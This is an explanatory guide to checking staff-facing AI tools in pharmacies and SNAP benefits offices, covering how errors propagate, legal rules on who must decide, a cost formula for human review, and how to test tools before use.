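# Checking AI assistants in pharmacies and public benefits offices

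## What the tools do and how errors reach people

A staff-facing assistant is an AI tool whose output goes to an employee, who decides what to do with it. In pharmacies, these tools can draft the directions on a label or compare the pills in a bottle with the prescription. In public benefits offices, they can answer questions about policy, read the documents applicants send in, and flag cases that may contain a mistake. Most of the benefits examples here concern the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food benefit formerly known as food stamps.

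Pharmacies and benefits offices both turn a written request into something a person depends on, through a series of steps that each rely on the result of the one before. If an early step introduces an error, later staff can end up checking their own work against it, and several careful people in a row can miss it.

### From prescription to patient

A technician or pharmacist first types the prescription's drug, strength, quantity and directions into the pharmacy's computer, or accepts what the prescriber's system sent. Prescribers write directions in shorthand, and an AI tool can draft the plain version for the label, turning "1 tab po bid" into "take one tablet by mouth twice a day". Errors in these drafts can be hard to notice. For example, people with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking the same dose every day can kill them, but a label that says "daily" instead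 of "weekly" still has normal grammar and layout.

In clinical review, the pharmacist checks whether the prescription suits the patient, given their allergies, kidney function and other medicines. Decision-support software helps by raising alerts, such as when two drugs interact badly. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reviews in which such software improved medication safety. But the software relies on the patient's record, so it can't raise an alert about a blood thinner bought at another pharmacy if nobody has entered it.

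A technician or a robot then fills the prescription by counting the tablets into a vial and labeling it. Software that counts from a camera image can mistake two touching tablets for one.

Product verification is the pharmacist's visual check that the medicine in the container is the one on the prescription. To help with this check, Lester and colleagues built a prototype model that predicts the National Drug Code, the number that identifies a product and its maker, from a photograph of the filled vial. The team trained and tested such models on 432,734 photographs from a mail-order pharmacy. About 42% showed white pills and half showed round ones, so many looked alike. The model's overall accuracy was 98.46%. If the tablets are right and the model misidentifies them, it advises the pharmacist to reject a good vial. If the tablets are wrong and the model identifies them as the right drug,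 it advises the pharmacist to accept a vial that could harm the patient. Nearly all vials are filled correctly, so most of the model's mistakes should be of the first kind, which only waste time.

At handover, staff match the package to the person and the pharmacist explains how to take the medicine. A language model can draft or translate the leaflet, and can omit a warning in the process. Many errors at this stage happen without AI. In the *2023 Specialty Pharmacy Aggregate Summary Performance Report* (2024) from URAC, an organisation that accredits pharmacies, the most common distribution error was a correctly addressed package delivered to the wrong address.

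None of the later steps reliably catches the error on the methotrexate label. At product verification, the pharmacist compares the tablets with the prescription and correctly finds that both are methotrexate. Even a perfect pill-image tool would show the same match.

### From application to benefit

Households apply for SNAP online, on paper or by phone, and staff who help them may ask a chatbot which programs fit and what forms they need. Nava, which has piloted such a chatbot for caseworkers, call-center staff and community health workers, describes the typical failures in *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*. The chatbot can give an answer that is correct for Texas but useless to someone in California, or cite a document that does not exist. One user wrote about an answer, "policy is out-of-date".

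At the interview, a caseworker asks who lives in the household, what they earn and what they pay in rent. Policy questions come up while the applicant waits. The One Big Beautiful Bill, a July 2025 federal law, extended SNAP work requirements to more people, including parents whose children are older than 14 (Alabama Public Radio, *As millions lose food aid nationwide, this SNAP office is doubling up*, 2026). An assistant that searches a manual that predates the law may tell the caseworker that the parent of a 16-year-old is exempt.

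Next, staff compare pay stubs, leases and identity papers with what the household said, and AI tools can pull the figures out of the scanned pages. A tool could mistake two weeks' pay for one week's, which would double the household's income on file.

At the determination step, a caseworker decides whether a household qualifies for benefits and how much it will receive. Some states now use software to flag cases that likely contain a mistake before the state pays benefits. The software can flag a correct case and delay a family's food benefits, or pass a case in which nobody entered the rent. It can also miss errors from earlier steps. If the household's income was doubled by mistake and the software checks only that figure, not the pay stub, the arithmetic will be correct and the software may miss the error.

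The office then sends a notice of its decision. An AI draft in plain language may be easier to read than the standard letter but still give the wrong reason for the decision or the wrong deadline to object. At renewal, the household proves its circumstances again, and the same tools can make new errors, such as counting wages from a job that has since ended. A household that disagrees with a decision can appeal and get a hearing. A model that summarises the file for the hearing can leave out the employer's letter that the dispute depends on.

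Appeals are the last check on errors, but they work only if the household notices the error and acts, which a misleading notice can prevent. Errors that reach people can be ruinous. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment benefits system, MiDAS, sent tens of thousands of residents messages citing them for wrongly taking payments. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the state finalised a $20 million settlement in 2024 over false fraud accusations against 3,000 people, and that more than 1,000 people had declared bankruptcy.

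### Tools for caseworkers in 2026

On May 8, 2026, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced a partnership with Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude. The first planned product is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which connects Claude to federal, state and county policy through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to data sources. The two organisations also plan tools that review eligibility documents and draft plain-language messages to recipients. They claim that every response will rest on verified policy and that caseworkers will get reliable, current answers to questions about specific cases. Most of these claims are about future performance, and the announcement contains no accuracy figures. A live connection to the right manual addresses one cause of error, the use of outdated rules or rules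 from another jurisdiction, but the model may still misread a rule or apply it to the wrong facts.

Nava offers limited evidence from use of its chatbot. Caseworkers gave a median answer of 8 when asked, on a scale from 0 to 10, how likely they were to recommend it to colleagues. This measures satisfaction rather than accuracy, since a caseworker who received a confident wrong answer and never found out could still rate the chatbot highly.

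Case flags have more money and urgency behind them. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in them. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) reports that Florida's budget set aside $4 million and required the state to find a vendor by September 1. Washington State has proposed a pilot. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems untested. States are hurrying because the 2025 law will make most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs. Florida's rate is 12.97%, and WLRN puts the possible cost to the state at $1 billion.

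### The vocabulary of checking

A handful of terms make it possible to say exactly how a check fails.

| Term | Meaning | In a pharmacy | In a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A named person accepts, changes or rejects an AI output before it takes effect | A pharmacist changes "daily" to "weekly" in drafted directions | A caseworker compares an extracted income figure with the pay stub, then saves it |
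| Wrong acceptance | An incorrect output or product passes a check | A pharmacist approves a vial of 10 mg tablets for a 5 mg prescription | A caseworker saves two weeks' pay as one week's |
| False alarm | A check marks a correct output, product or case as wrong | An image tool rejects the right drug because the tablet has a new look | A tool flags a household whose benefit is correct |
| Catch rate | The share of errors presented to a check that the check finds | A pharmacist stops 8 of 10 misfilled vials: 80% | A reviewer finds 6 of 10 wrong benefit amounts: 60% |
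| Overreliance | Following wrong AI advice where the person alone would have done better | A pharmacist sees a different imprint but trusts the green tick | A caseworker who knows the rule adopts the chatbot's wrong version |
| Underreliance | Rejecting or ignoring AI advice that is right | A pharmacist waves away a correct warning after a morning of false ones | A caseworker ignores a correct flag because the last three were mistaken |

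Overreliance is also called automation bias. Lester and colleagues pair it with automation aversion, in which people quickly and lastingly lose trust in an AI after seeing it make an error, even if it outperforms them overall. So some staff in an office can rely too much on a tool because they have not yet seen it fail, while colleagues who have seen it fail rely on it too little.

A check's catch rate means little without its false alarm rate. If 10 of 1,000 vials are misfilled, a check that catches 80% of misfills but also stops 5% of good vials will find 8 errors, miss 2, and raise about 50 false alarms. About six in seven stops will be false alarms, and whoever handles the stops will learn to expect them to be false.

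### How often people err without AI

A tool should be compared with the staff who would otherwise do the work, who also make mistakes. Lester and colleagues put dispensing errors at 1.5% of all prescriptions, a figure they take from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of community pharmacy error rates in the USA* (2018). For that review, Campbell, Patel and colleagues searched for US studies from 1993 to 2015 and found only 11 articles that qualified. Much of that evidence predates today's pharmacy software. However, *Dispensing error rates in pharmacy*, a 2024 worldwide meta-analysis by Um and colleagues, gave a similar estimate of 1.6% (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.1%).

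The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the individual studies behind the worldwide figure found rates from 0 to 33%, according to a later paper, *The Dispensing Error Rate in an App-Based, Semaglutide-Supported Weight-Loss Service*. The biggest reason for this range was that some researchers divided errors by the number of patients, and others by doses or items. Pharmacies that count their own errors report far lower rates. Specialty pharmacies told URAC that 99.98% of their 2023 prescriptions went out without a dispensing error, and mail-order pharmacies reported 99.99% in URAC's *2023 Mail Service Pharmacy Aggregate Summary Performance Report* (2024). In Sweden, where the law requires pharmacies to report errors, staff reported 14.99 errors per 100,000 items in December 2007, according to *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors*.

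For scale, here is what each rate would mean in a pharmacy that fills 67,601 prescriptions a year, the latest average for US independents.

| Source of the rate | Rate | Errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| US studies, 1993–2015 (Campbell and colleagues, as cited by Lester and colleagues) | 1.5% | about 1,014 |
| Specialty pharmacies, 2023 (URAC) | 0.02% | about 14 |
| Swedish error reports, December 2007 | 0.015% | about 10 |
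| Mail-order pharmacies, 2023 (URAC) | 0.01% | about 7 |

Some of this hundredfold gap may be real, since a mail-order plant with robots differs from a shop counter. But much of it probably arises because some studies count errors that researchers looked for, while others count only errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. A vendor who compares a tool's measured error rate with a pharmacy's reported one is comparing two different things. A tool that only identifies pills would also miss the main dispensing errors, which were wrong quantity at the mail-order pharmacies and wrong quantity or wrong instructions at the specialty ones.

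The workload figures also conflict. Lester and colleagues write that the average community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, citing a press release from the National Community Pharmacists Association, which represents independent pharmacies. But that release, NCPA (2023), gives 66,218 prescriptions per store for 2022, or 1,273 a week. The 1,215 figure fits the 2021 total of 63,228 much better, and both totals cover independents only. The next year's edition, as reproduced in Chain Drug Review's *NCPA Releases 2024 Digest Report*, gives 59,758 for 2022. The 67,601 figure comes from NCPA (2025) and refers to 2024. A sensible working range for an independent pharmacy is 1,150 to 1,300 prescriptions a week. At 1,300, a 1.5% error rate means about 20 errors a week.

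The usual benchmark for SNAP is the payment error rate, which adds overpayments and underpayments together as a share of the benefits issued. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to Blake, who also notes that the errors are largely unintentional. The rate measures dollars, not the share of cases that caseworkers get wrong, and some of the errors start with households, for instance when someone reports a new job late. Because the rate does not measure how often caseworkers misread a pay stub, an office that wants to know whether a document reader does better than its staff has to test both on the same documents.

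### Why a person in the loop is not yet a check

Agencies often respond to worries about these tools by saying that a human makes the decisions. Angela Ramirez, who heads Washington's Department of Social and Health Services, told TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026) that the proposed pilot would flag cases for people to review and would not determine eligibility. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (August 2025), from APHSA, the national association of human services agencies, stated that SNAP policy does not allow AI to make decisions. Such rules establish who formally makes the decision, but that person's ability to notice an error and act on it depends on having the evidence, time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

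Evidence means the pay stub shown beside the extracted figure, or the policy text shown beside the answer. Nava's chatbot shows the policy text. Its language model writes a summary and lists the paragraphs it used, and the chatbot then copies those paragraphs from the official documents, with links. Because the model doesn't write the quotations, they are unlikely to be invented. The model can still choose the wrong paragraph or summarise the right one badly, and a caseworker will discover this only by reading the quotation.

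Caseworkers told Nava that the chatbot helped them by confirming what they already knew and by filling gaps in their knowledge. They can spot a mistake from memory only when they already know the answer. When they do not, which is when the tool is most useful to them, checking its answer against the source text depends on the quality of that text and their ability to follow it.

Time is the easiest of the four to calculate. Lester and colleagues report that pharmacists spend 30 to 48% of their time verifying medications, citing a time-and-motion study by Karia and colleagues (2022) and a study of pharmacy workflow by Hohmeier and colleagues (2020). If one pharmacist covers 1,300 prescriptions in a 50-hour week, that leaves roughly 40 to 65 seconds to verify each one, including interruptions. In benefits offices, the time pressure comes from paperwork. Alabama Public Radio reports that San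 Diego County processed over 830,000 more mailed documents between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and that mail makes up only about a third of what comes in. If a manager introduces an AI tool and raises the daily quota to match, staff may still have to confirm the tool's output without enough time to do it.

Workers' authority depends partly on the law and partly on what happens to them when they disagree. In *Beyond Prescription Volume*, Mostafavi (2026) recalls that when he managed a busy chain pharmacy, the number of prescriptions sold could determine the manager's bonus. Every vial a pharmacist sends back works against that number. The incentive in SNAP is also lopsided, though less visibly. The payment error rate covers only benefits that the state issued, so wrongly turning a household away does not raise it. A caseworker who overrules a mistaken flag and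 pays the family therefore risks raising the state's error rate, a risk the caseworker could avoid by following the flag and denying them.

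## Sorting tasks by legal duty and by the cost of an error

A benefits office or pharmacy with several AI tools can't check every output with equal care. For some tasks, the law requires a particular kind of person to make the decision, however accurate the software is. For all other tasks, the right amount of checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do, who would bear it, and how many mistakes the check would catch. The legal question comes first because these factors can't override a legal requirement.

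### Decisions only SNAP merit staff may make

The Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use merit staff, civil servants hired under a merit system, to certify households for SNAP. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees the program, says certification functions include interviewing applicants, determining eligibility and benefit levels, and making case changes that may affect eligibility or benefits. The regulation *Program administration and personnel requirements* (eCFR) bars volunteers and others who don't work for the state agency from conducting certification interviews.

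This rule applies no matter how accurate the tool is. Even if a document reader pulls the right income from 9,999 pay stubs in 10,000, a merit worker must still make the determination that depends on that income, though the rule doesn't require the worker to open the pay stub.

The merit staffing rule may loosen. In March 2025 the federal Office of Personnel Management advised that states could choose their own staffing methods where no other law requires a particular one. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers*, a memo of May 14, 2026, USDA tells states that it is reviewing how this advice fits with the Food and Nutrition Act and invites them to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit personnel certify households. The invitation concerns which people may make these decisions and doesn't mention software. USDA's *Core Requirements* page still limits interviews and eligibility decisions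 to merit staff.

### What states may automate, and when they must ask

For the work around those decisions, the main guidance is USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo of February 24, 2025 from the department's Food and Nutrition Service (FNS). It revised a version from January 2024. (The agency became the Food and Nutrition Administration on June 1, 2026, according to a USDA website notice, but its documents from before then use the old name.)

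FNS defines robotic process automation as bots that follow fixed rules on structured inputs, without discretion, and artificial intelligence as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The memo has a chart of uses that FNS has acknowledged as "major changes", which a state must report to FNS. A state must get FNS's approval before it uses AI, or any other advanced automation, that isn't in the chart. The chart includes several chatbots and voice agents that answer routine questions, so the need for approval doesn't depend only on whether a tool is a bot or AI.

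| State | What the automation does | What the merit worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Scans documents and uploads them to the eligibility system | Assigns them to a case |
| Georgia | Fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches | Reviews the case and recertifies the household |
| Illinois | Processes periodic reports in which nothing has changed | Processes reports that are incomplete or show changes |
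| New Mexico | Registers applications from people the system already knows | Registers the rest |
| Texas | Compares death records with cases and sends an adverse notice to one-person households reported deceased | The chart lists no step |

In the first four rows, a person takes over from the automation where judgement begins. The Texas bot, by contrast, collects data from the state's Bureau of Vital Statistics and the Social Security Administration, looks for a perfect match in the eligibility system, and updates the case itself when it finds one, which triggers a Notice of Adverse Action. FNS presumably accepts notification alone because the logic is simple and the match is strict. But if the death record is wrong, a living person gets the notice and is about to lose their food benefits. Matching records from both agencies may not protect them, because states report deaths to Social Security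 and can pass on their mistakes.

By contrast, an assistant that searches the policy manual for caseworkers can't close a case or send a letter, and a caseworker reads everything it writes. But the chart doesn't include such a tool, so under the memo's wording a state needs prior approval for it. FNS sorts uses by type of technology and by how much they differ from what it has already seen. A state that treated the notification list as a list of low-risk uses would check the Texas bot too little.

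Under eCFR's *Major changes in program design*, a state must notify FNS at least 120 days before it begins a major change or signs a contract for it, but it doesn't need FNS's approval. According to Robinson's *Supporting Statement*, written for FNS to justify the paperwork, FNS staff then decide whether the change meets the criteria, clear up anything ambiguous with the state, and send a letter of acknowledgement that sets out the reports due each quarter.

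A request for approval must contain much more. The state must show how the tool's design and use reduce bias, and explain its expected effects on access to the program, merit staff's duties, security, fair administration and privacy. It must also summarise its procedures for auditing the technology's individual actions to support an appeal, and for monitoring accuracy and equity over time.

To meet the audit requirement, the state has to ask for case-level records in the vendor's contract. Suppose a household appeals in June after its case was closed in March. An accuracy figure of 97% won't help the hearing officer. The office needs to reconstruct what the tool read in that case, what it produced, which version was running, and who accepted the output. It can't do this if the vendor keeps only the latest version and monthly totals.

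The memo's approval group includes tools that flag case materials for review beyond standard processing and tools that use machine learning. These seem to include much of what states are now buying to reduce payment errors. In late July 2026, the ACLU of Michigan requested records on the state's tool for reviewing SNAP cases before payment. Michigan Public reports that the group wants to know whether the state secured federal approval. Florida's legislature went further, telling the state's benefits agency to hire a vendor that could use machine learning for "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations", according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026). Software can look for wrong determinations if FNS approves, but a merit worker has to make any correction that changes a household's benefit, because that is a certification function.

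A state needs a waiver to use automation to carry out policies outside the regulations. If the policies contradict the Act, the state needs a demonstration project, which must have a robust evaluation and no net cost. Software that certified households without a merit worker would presumably need such a project.

FNS prints on each page of the memo that guidance lacks the force of law unless a statute authorises it or a contract incorporates it. The Act and regulations support the merit-staff rule and the duty to notify more firmly than the approval requirement for AI. Ignoring the memo would still be risky for a state, because it depends on FNS for benefit funding and, since October 2026, for a quarter of its administrative costs.

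### Later SNAP guidance

USDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published on January 7 as Federal Register notice 2026-00091, is an estimate of paperwork, not a newer policy on automation. The department expects 20 states a year to report 40 changes, of which 33 will qualify as major. The previous estimate assumed 13 states. USDA attributes the increase partly to bots and partly to states' use of non-merit personnel.

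According to the notice, a state must report from the quarter before the pilot until a year after full implementation, with separate figures for households that include an elderly or disabled member. Those figures could help FNS notice if a voice agent speeds up applications on average but callers who can't hear it well give up.

USDA's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) gives a total of 14,620 hours a year, which FNS raised from 13,520 after officials from Kentucky, Tennessee and Ohio commented on the workload. Robinson allows 70 hours for a notification and 75 for each quarterly report, and a change usually requires four reports. One ordinary change therefore takes about 370 hours of reporting, or roughly $27,000 at the wage in the same document. A state should include this cost in the price of a bot that saves each caseworker a few minutes.

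USDA's *Process and Technology Improvement Grants* (2026), a call for applications from May 20, 2026, is the clearest sign that the 2025 memo remained in use. FNS will fund only automation it has acknowledged as a major change, and it refers applicants to the memo's chart for examples. The call also suggests "risk assessment tools" that flag cases more likely to contain payment errors, but the chart includes no tool quite like that. A state planning one would be wise to get FNS's view in writing.

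USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out principles for AI in nutrition benefits under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its advice may still be sensible, but a state shouldn't treat it as the current rule without checking.

### Decisions pharmacists must make

Pharmacies have no single equivalent of the FNS memo, because each state licenses its own pharmacists and writes its own practice rules. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 sets one federal minimum. For patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, states must provide for a review of drug therapy before the pharmacy fills or delivers each prescription. The review checks for duplicate treatments, wrong doses or durations, signs of misuse, and conflicts with the patient's illnesses, allergies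 or other drugs. The pharmacist must also offer to discuss the medicine with the patient. Many states have extended these duties to all patients.

Software has done much of this screening for decades, and the federal statute doesn't forbid it. The judgement that follows is harder to delegate to software. A program can report that two drugs interact, but somebody has to decide whether a particular patient should take them together at the prescribed doses. The statutory list includes wrong doses, so this review covers directions that turn a weekly medicine into a daily one, even if an AI tool wrote them.

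State rules differ more on the final product check. California requires a pharmacist to verify and document a technician's dispensing work, with exceptions for some hospital settings. Iowa lets trained technicians verify the product under certain conditions, which frees pharmacists for clinical work. Both states assign the duty to a person, and a pill-image model's approval doesn't fulfill it. Before copying a workflow from another state, a pharmacy should find out who may do the check in its own state, whether that person may work from a photograph, and whose name must go on the record.

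### US federal and European rules on high-stakes AI

US federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on April 3, 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memo doesn't bind state benefits offices or private pharmacies, but either could use it as a checklist.

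The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output, and stop the system. The public authority using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for such systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

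### Ranking tasks by consequence

Once an office knows who must decide, it has to work out how closely that person should check the assistant's work. This depends mostly on how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how soon it would happen, how likely someone is to discover the mistake in time, and who would bear the loss.

| Mistake | Severity | Reversible? | Time until harm | Chance of later discovery | Who bears the loss |
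|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly methotrexate labeled daily | Can be fatal | Only if caught early | Days | Low | Patient |
| Wrong date in a refill note | Usually a wasted trip | Yes | Days or weeks | High | Patient and staff, slightly |
| Wrongful closure of a SNAP case | Weeks without food benefits | The money, yes; missed meals, no | Next payment date | Depends on the household | Household |
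| $20-a-month overpayment | Small at first | Mostly | Months | Moderate | Government, then perhaps the household |

Methotrexate shows how these properties combine. A common dose for rheumatoid arthritis is 15 mg once a week, taken as six 2.5 mg tablets. If the label mistakenly says "daily", the patient finishes a four-week supply of 24 tablets in four days. The drug interferes with folate, which the body needs to make new cells, so an overdose can damage the bone marrow and the lining of the mouth and gut, which can lead to infection or bleeding. An antidote, folinic acid, works best early, but a patient who is following the label has no reason to seek help. The first sign of the error may be a phone call asking for more tablets, and a busy technician could assume the patient lost the bottle. The pharmacy cannot ban the word "daily" for this drug because some cancer treatments use it on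 consecutive days, so someone has to know what the patient is taking it for.

If a technician mistypes the date in a refill note, the patient turns up too early, or the next person to open the record corrects it. The task's rank still depends on the medicine, because the same mistake in a note about insulin could leave someone without a drug they need every day.

Wrongly closing a household's case does more harm than the dollar amount suggests. If a tool assigns another person's wages to a household and a caseworker accepts the figure, the household may learn of the closure when its card fails at the supermarket. The state can restore the money later, but by then the family may have skipped meals or spent the rent on food. A small overpayment does almost no harm in the first month, but the harm grows because federal rules let states reclaim overpayments even when the agency made the mistake.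 An extra $20 a month becomes a $240 debt after a year.

It's better to ask whether an error will probably cause harm before anyone discovers it than to score each property from 1 to 5 and add up the points. In a total, a good score on one property could hide a fatal score on another. If harm will probably come first, as with methotrexate, later checks can't help the person harmed, so somebody has to catch the error before the output takes effect. If someone will probably discover the error before it causes harm, the office can rely more on correcting it afterwards.

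It matters who bears the loss from an error, because offices tend to focus on their own losses. According to Can We Still Govern?'s *The Looming SNAP Crisis No One Is Talking About*, the federal penalty for high payment error rates starts on October 1, 2027, and only nine states were below the 6% cutoff in fiscal 2025. The penalties could range from $15 million to $1.9 billion a year. Overpayments raise a state's error rate but wrongful closures don't, so a state that looked only at its own budget could treat the $20 overpayment as a worse error than the closure.

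Arizona's attorney general and 20 others want Congress to repeal or delay the penalty, according to KJZZ's *Mayes, coalition of attorneys general ask incoming lawmakers to stop further SNAP* (2026). They argue that the error rate doesn't measure fraud or taxpayer money lost, and that a state with a true rate of 8% could get a much higher or lower figure depending on the sample. They have an obvious interest in avoiding the penalty, but their point about sampling is sound in principle, and it gives a state near the cutoff even more reason to fear overpayments. Arizona has cut far more people from SNAP than any other state since the law passed. That doesn't prove the cases were closed wrongly, but it is a reason to check them.

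### When checking every item pays

For tasks in the middle of the ranking, a short calculation can show whether a person should check every item. The check is worthwhile if

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is the expected saving per item. The tool's output is wrong with probability p, the check catches a wrong output with probability d, and each caught error avoids a loss of L. The right side is the expected cost. Every check costs c in staff time. The output is correct with probability 1 − p, the check wrongly stops a correct output with probability f, and each false alarm costs F.

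In an invented example, a tool makes mistakes in 2% of items. The check costs $2 per item, catches 80% of the mistakes, and wrongly stops 1% of correct items at a cost of $50 each. The right side is $2 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $50, or $2.49, and p·d on the left side is 0.02 × 0.8, or 0.016. Dividing $2.49 by 0.016 gives a break-even loss of about $156.

Checking 1,000 items at $2.49 each costs $2,490 and catches 16 of the 20 errors. If each error would cost $500, the checks avoid $8,000 in losses, so the office should check everything. If each error would cost $50, the checks avoid only $800 in losses, which is less than they cost. The office may still want to check a sample of those items, because otherwise it won't know if the error rate rises.

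The answer is quite sensitive to how well people check.

| What changes | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (figures above) | $156 |
| The check catches 40% instead of 80% | $311 |
| It wrongly stops 5% of correct items instead of 1% | $278 |
| Both of the above | $556 |
| The tool errs in 0.2% of items instead of 2% | $1,562 |

When staff are tired or rushed, a check that was worth doing at $500 per error costs more than it saves. The manager could drop the check or repair it, and repairing it is often better because errors are still getting through. A second check is harder to justify than the first, because only about 0.4% of the items that passed the first are still wrong. An equally good second check would break even at about $760 per error. In practice it would probably do worse, because the remaining errors are the ones the first checker found hard to see.

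Public claims about AI tools often leave out numbers required for this calculation. Michigan Public quotes the state health department's chief operating officer telling a Senate subcommittee that an AI tool had helped staff do 17,500 case reads in three months. In about 1,500 reads, he said, it had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors. If the 1,500 were a sample of all the reads, the tool found about $100 of potential error per read. If they were the only reads among the 17,500 in which it found anything, it found less than $9 per read. Suppose each read costs $2 in staff time and the tool holds up 3% of correct cases, at a cost of $300 to each household. The right side of the rule is then about $10, so the program's benefit far exceeds its cost under the first interpretation but falls short under the second. The errors were also only "potential", and Michigan Public's report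 gives no false-alarm rate.

Using an average for L, the loss from an error, can be dangerous. Suppose an error on one of 20,000 labels would cost $1 million and an error on any of the others would cost $50. The average loss is about $100, below the $156 break-even point, so under the rule the pharmacy would check none of them, including the one where an error could be lethal. The pharmacy has to sort the labels by consequence first and then apply the rule to each group. It also needs an error rate for each group, since a tool that errs on 2% of all labels may err much more often on those with unusual directions.

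### Where a single price fails

The rule can be applied to deaths because US regulators put a dollar value on preventing one, usually above $10 million. With L at $10 million and the other figures as before, checking every item is worth the cost unless errors are rarer than about one in 3.2 million. Most labeling errors won't kill, so suppose that one in a hundred would. Checking is then worth the cost unless errors are rarer than one in 32,000. To show with 95% confidence that a tool is that reliable on methotrexate labels, a pharmacy would need to see it produce about 96,000 in a row without a mistake. No pharmacy could gather enough evidence to justify skipping the check, so the exact value placed on a death hardly matters.

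Legal rights are harder to fit into the rule. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their aid, despite the extra expense. A household that loses benefits without proper notice has been wronged even if it turns out to have been ineligible, but the rule would count that loss as zero. Six years later, however, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court weighed the private interest, the risk of a wrongful decision, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government, which closely resemble L, p, d and c. It then let the government stop disability benefits without a prior hearing. Judges therefore do weigh costs when they decide how much procedure people are owed, but the minimum they set applies to everyone in the program. An office can't go below it for one household, even if its own calculation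 favours a cheaper process.

The rule also adds up losses as if they all fell on the same party. In a program that flags overpayments, governments get the savings, while false alarms delay food for households whose benefits were correct. Suppose that reviewing 1,000 cases saves $5,000 and delays 20 correct payments of $150 each. If the office counts each delay as a $150 loss, the program comes out $2,000 ahead before staff costs. But $150 matters far more to a family that is short of food than to a state government, and the family never agreed to the trade. The office could multiply household losses by three or five to reflect this, but there is no agreed multiplier, and the people choosing it would work for the government that keeps the savings. Phil Mayer, an ACLU of Michigan attorney, raised a similar concern to Michigan Public about using AI where there are "incentives to deny the benefits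 in error".

These problems are a reason to set a few minimum checks that apply whatever the formula gives. In a benefits office, a merit worker could look at the original evidence before any action that closes a case or cuts a benefit. A person would then see the Texas bot's match and could call the household before the notice goes out. For a short list of drugs that can kill if taken at the wrong frequency, a pharmacist could compare the label directions with the original prescription and the reason for treatment. Offices and pharmacies can then use the formula to decide how much checking to add elsewhere.

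The list needs to stay short, because all mandatory checks draw on the same staff time. At 1,300 prescriptions a week, checking 2% of them adds 26 checks, or 52 minutes at two minutes each. Checking half would take almost 22 hours, and pharmacists without that time would start approving prescriptions without really checking them, including those for methotrexate.

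## Testing a tool before staff use it

The break-even rule needs an error rate for each group of tasks, and an office can get one only by testing the tool on cases like its own. The work goes in this order:

1. Write down the task and the worst errors the tool could make.
2. Build a test set from errors that really occur.
3. Have two experts independently fix the right answer to each case.
4. Set a pass mark for each level of consequence.
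5. Run the test.
6. Run the tool in shadow, on live cases that its output can't affect.
7. Test again with staff using the tool.
8. Decide.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because a manager who already knows that the tool scored 94% will find it easy to decide that 94% is enough.

### The task and its worst errors

The description of the task should be specific enough to show what the test leaves out. For example, "Draft English label directions for tablets and capsules from electronic prescriptions, for a pharmacist to confirm" doesn't cover injections, handwritten prescriptions or Spanish labels. Even if the tool passes, the pharmacy has no evidence of how well the tool handles those.

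The list of worst errors should be worded precisely enough that two people would grade the same output the same way. *Large language models management of complex medication regimens* (2025) had seven critical care pharmacists review treatment plans that four AI models had drafted for seven intensive-care patients. The pharmacists didn't know which model had written which plan, and each used their own judgement about whether a plan contained a life-threatening recommendation. At least one pharmacist found such a recommendation in every GPT-3.5 plan, but only 19 of the 49 individual reviews (39%) reported one. The researchers ran the models in late 2023, so these rates are out of date. A pharmacy could instead call an error grave if the label tells the patient to take at least twice the prescribed amount in a week. Graders can apply that rule, though it is crude and needs a companion rule for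 doses that are too low.

### Building the test set

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a 770-question test of SNAP rules as California applies them. The researchers started from official quality-control data, which record the mistakes that reviewers find in SNAP cases. They kept only agency mistakes from 2017 to 2022, such as misapplying a policy or failing to verify income, and selected the common ones using cutoffs such as 200 occurrences. For each common combination of topic and mistake, GPT-4 wrote five multiple-choice questions. Quality-control auditors from two states then edited the questions and had the researchers improve GPT-4's instructions where the results were poor. According to *SNAP scenarios*, the team's data release page, the auditors chose from more than 3,400 generated questions, and at least two of them reviewed every answer.

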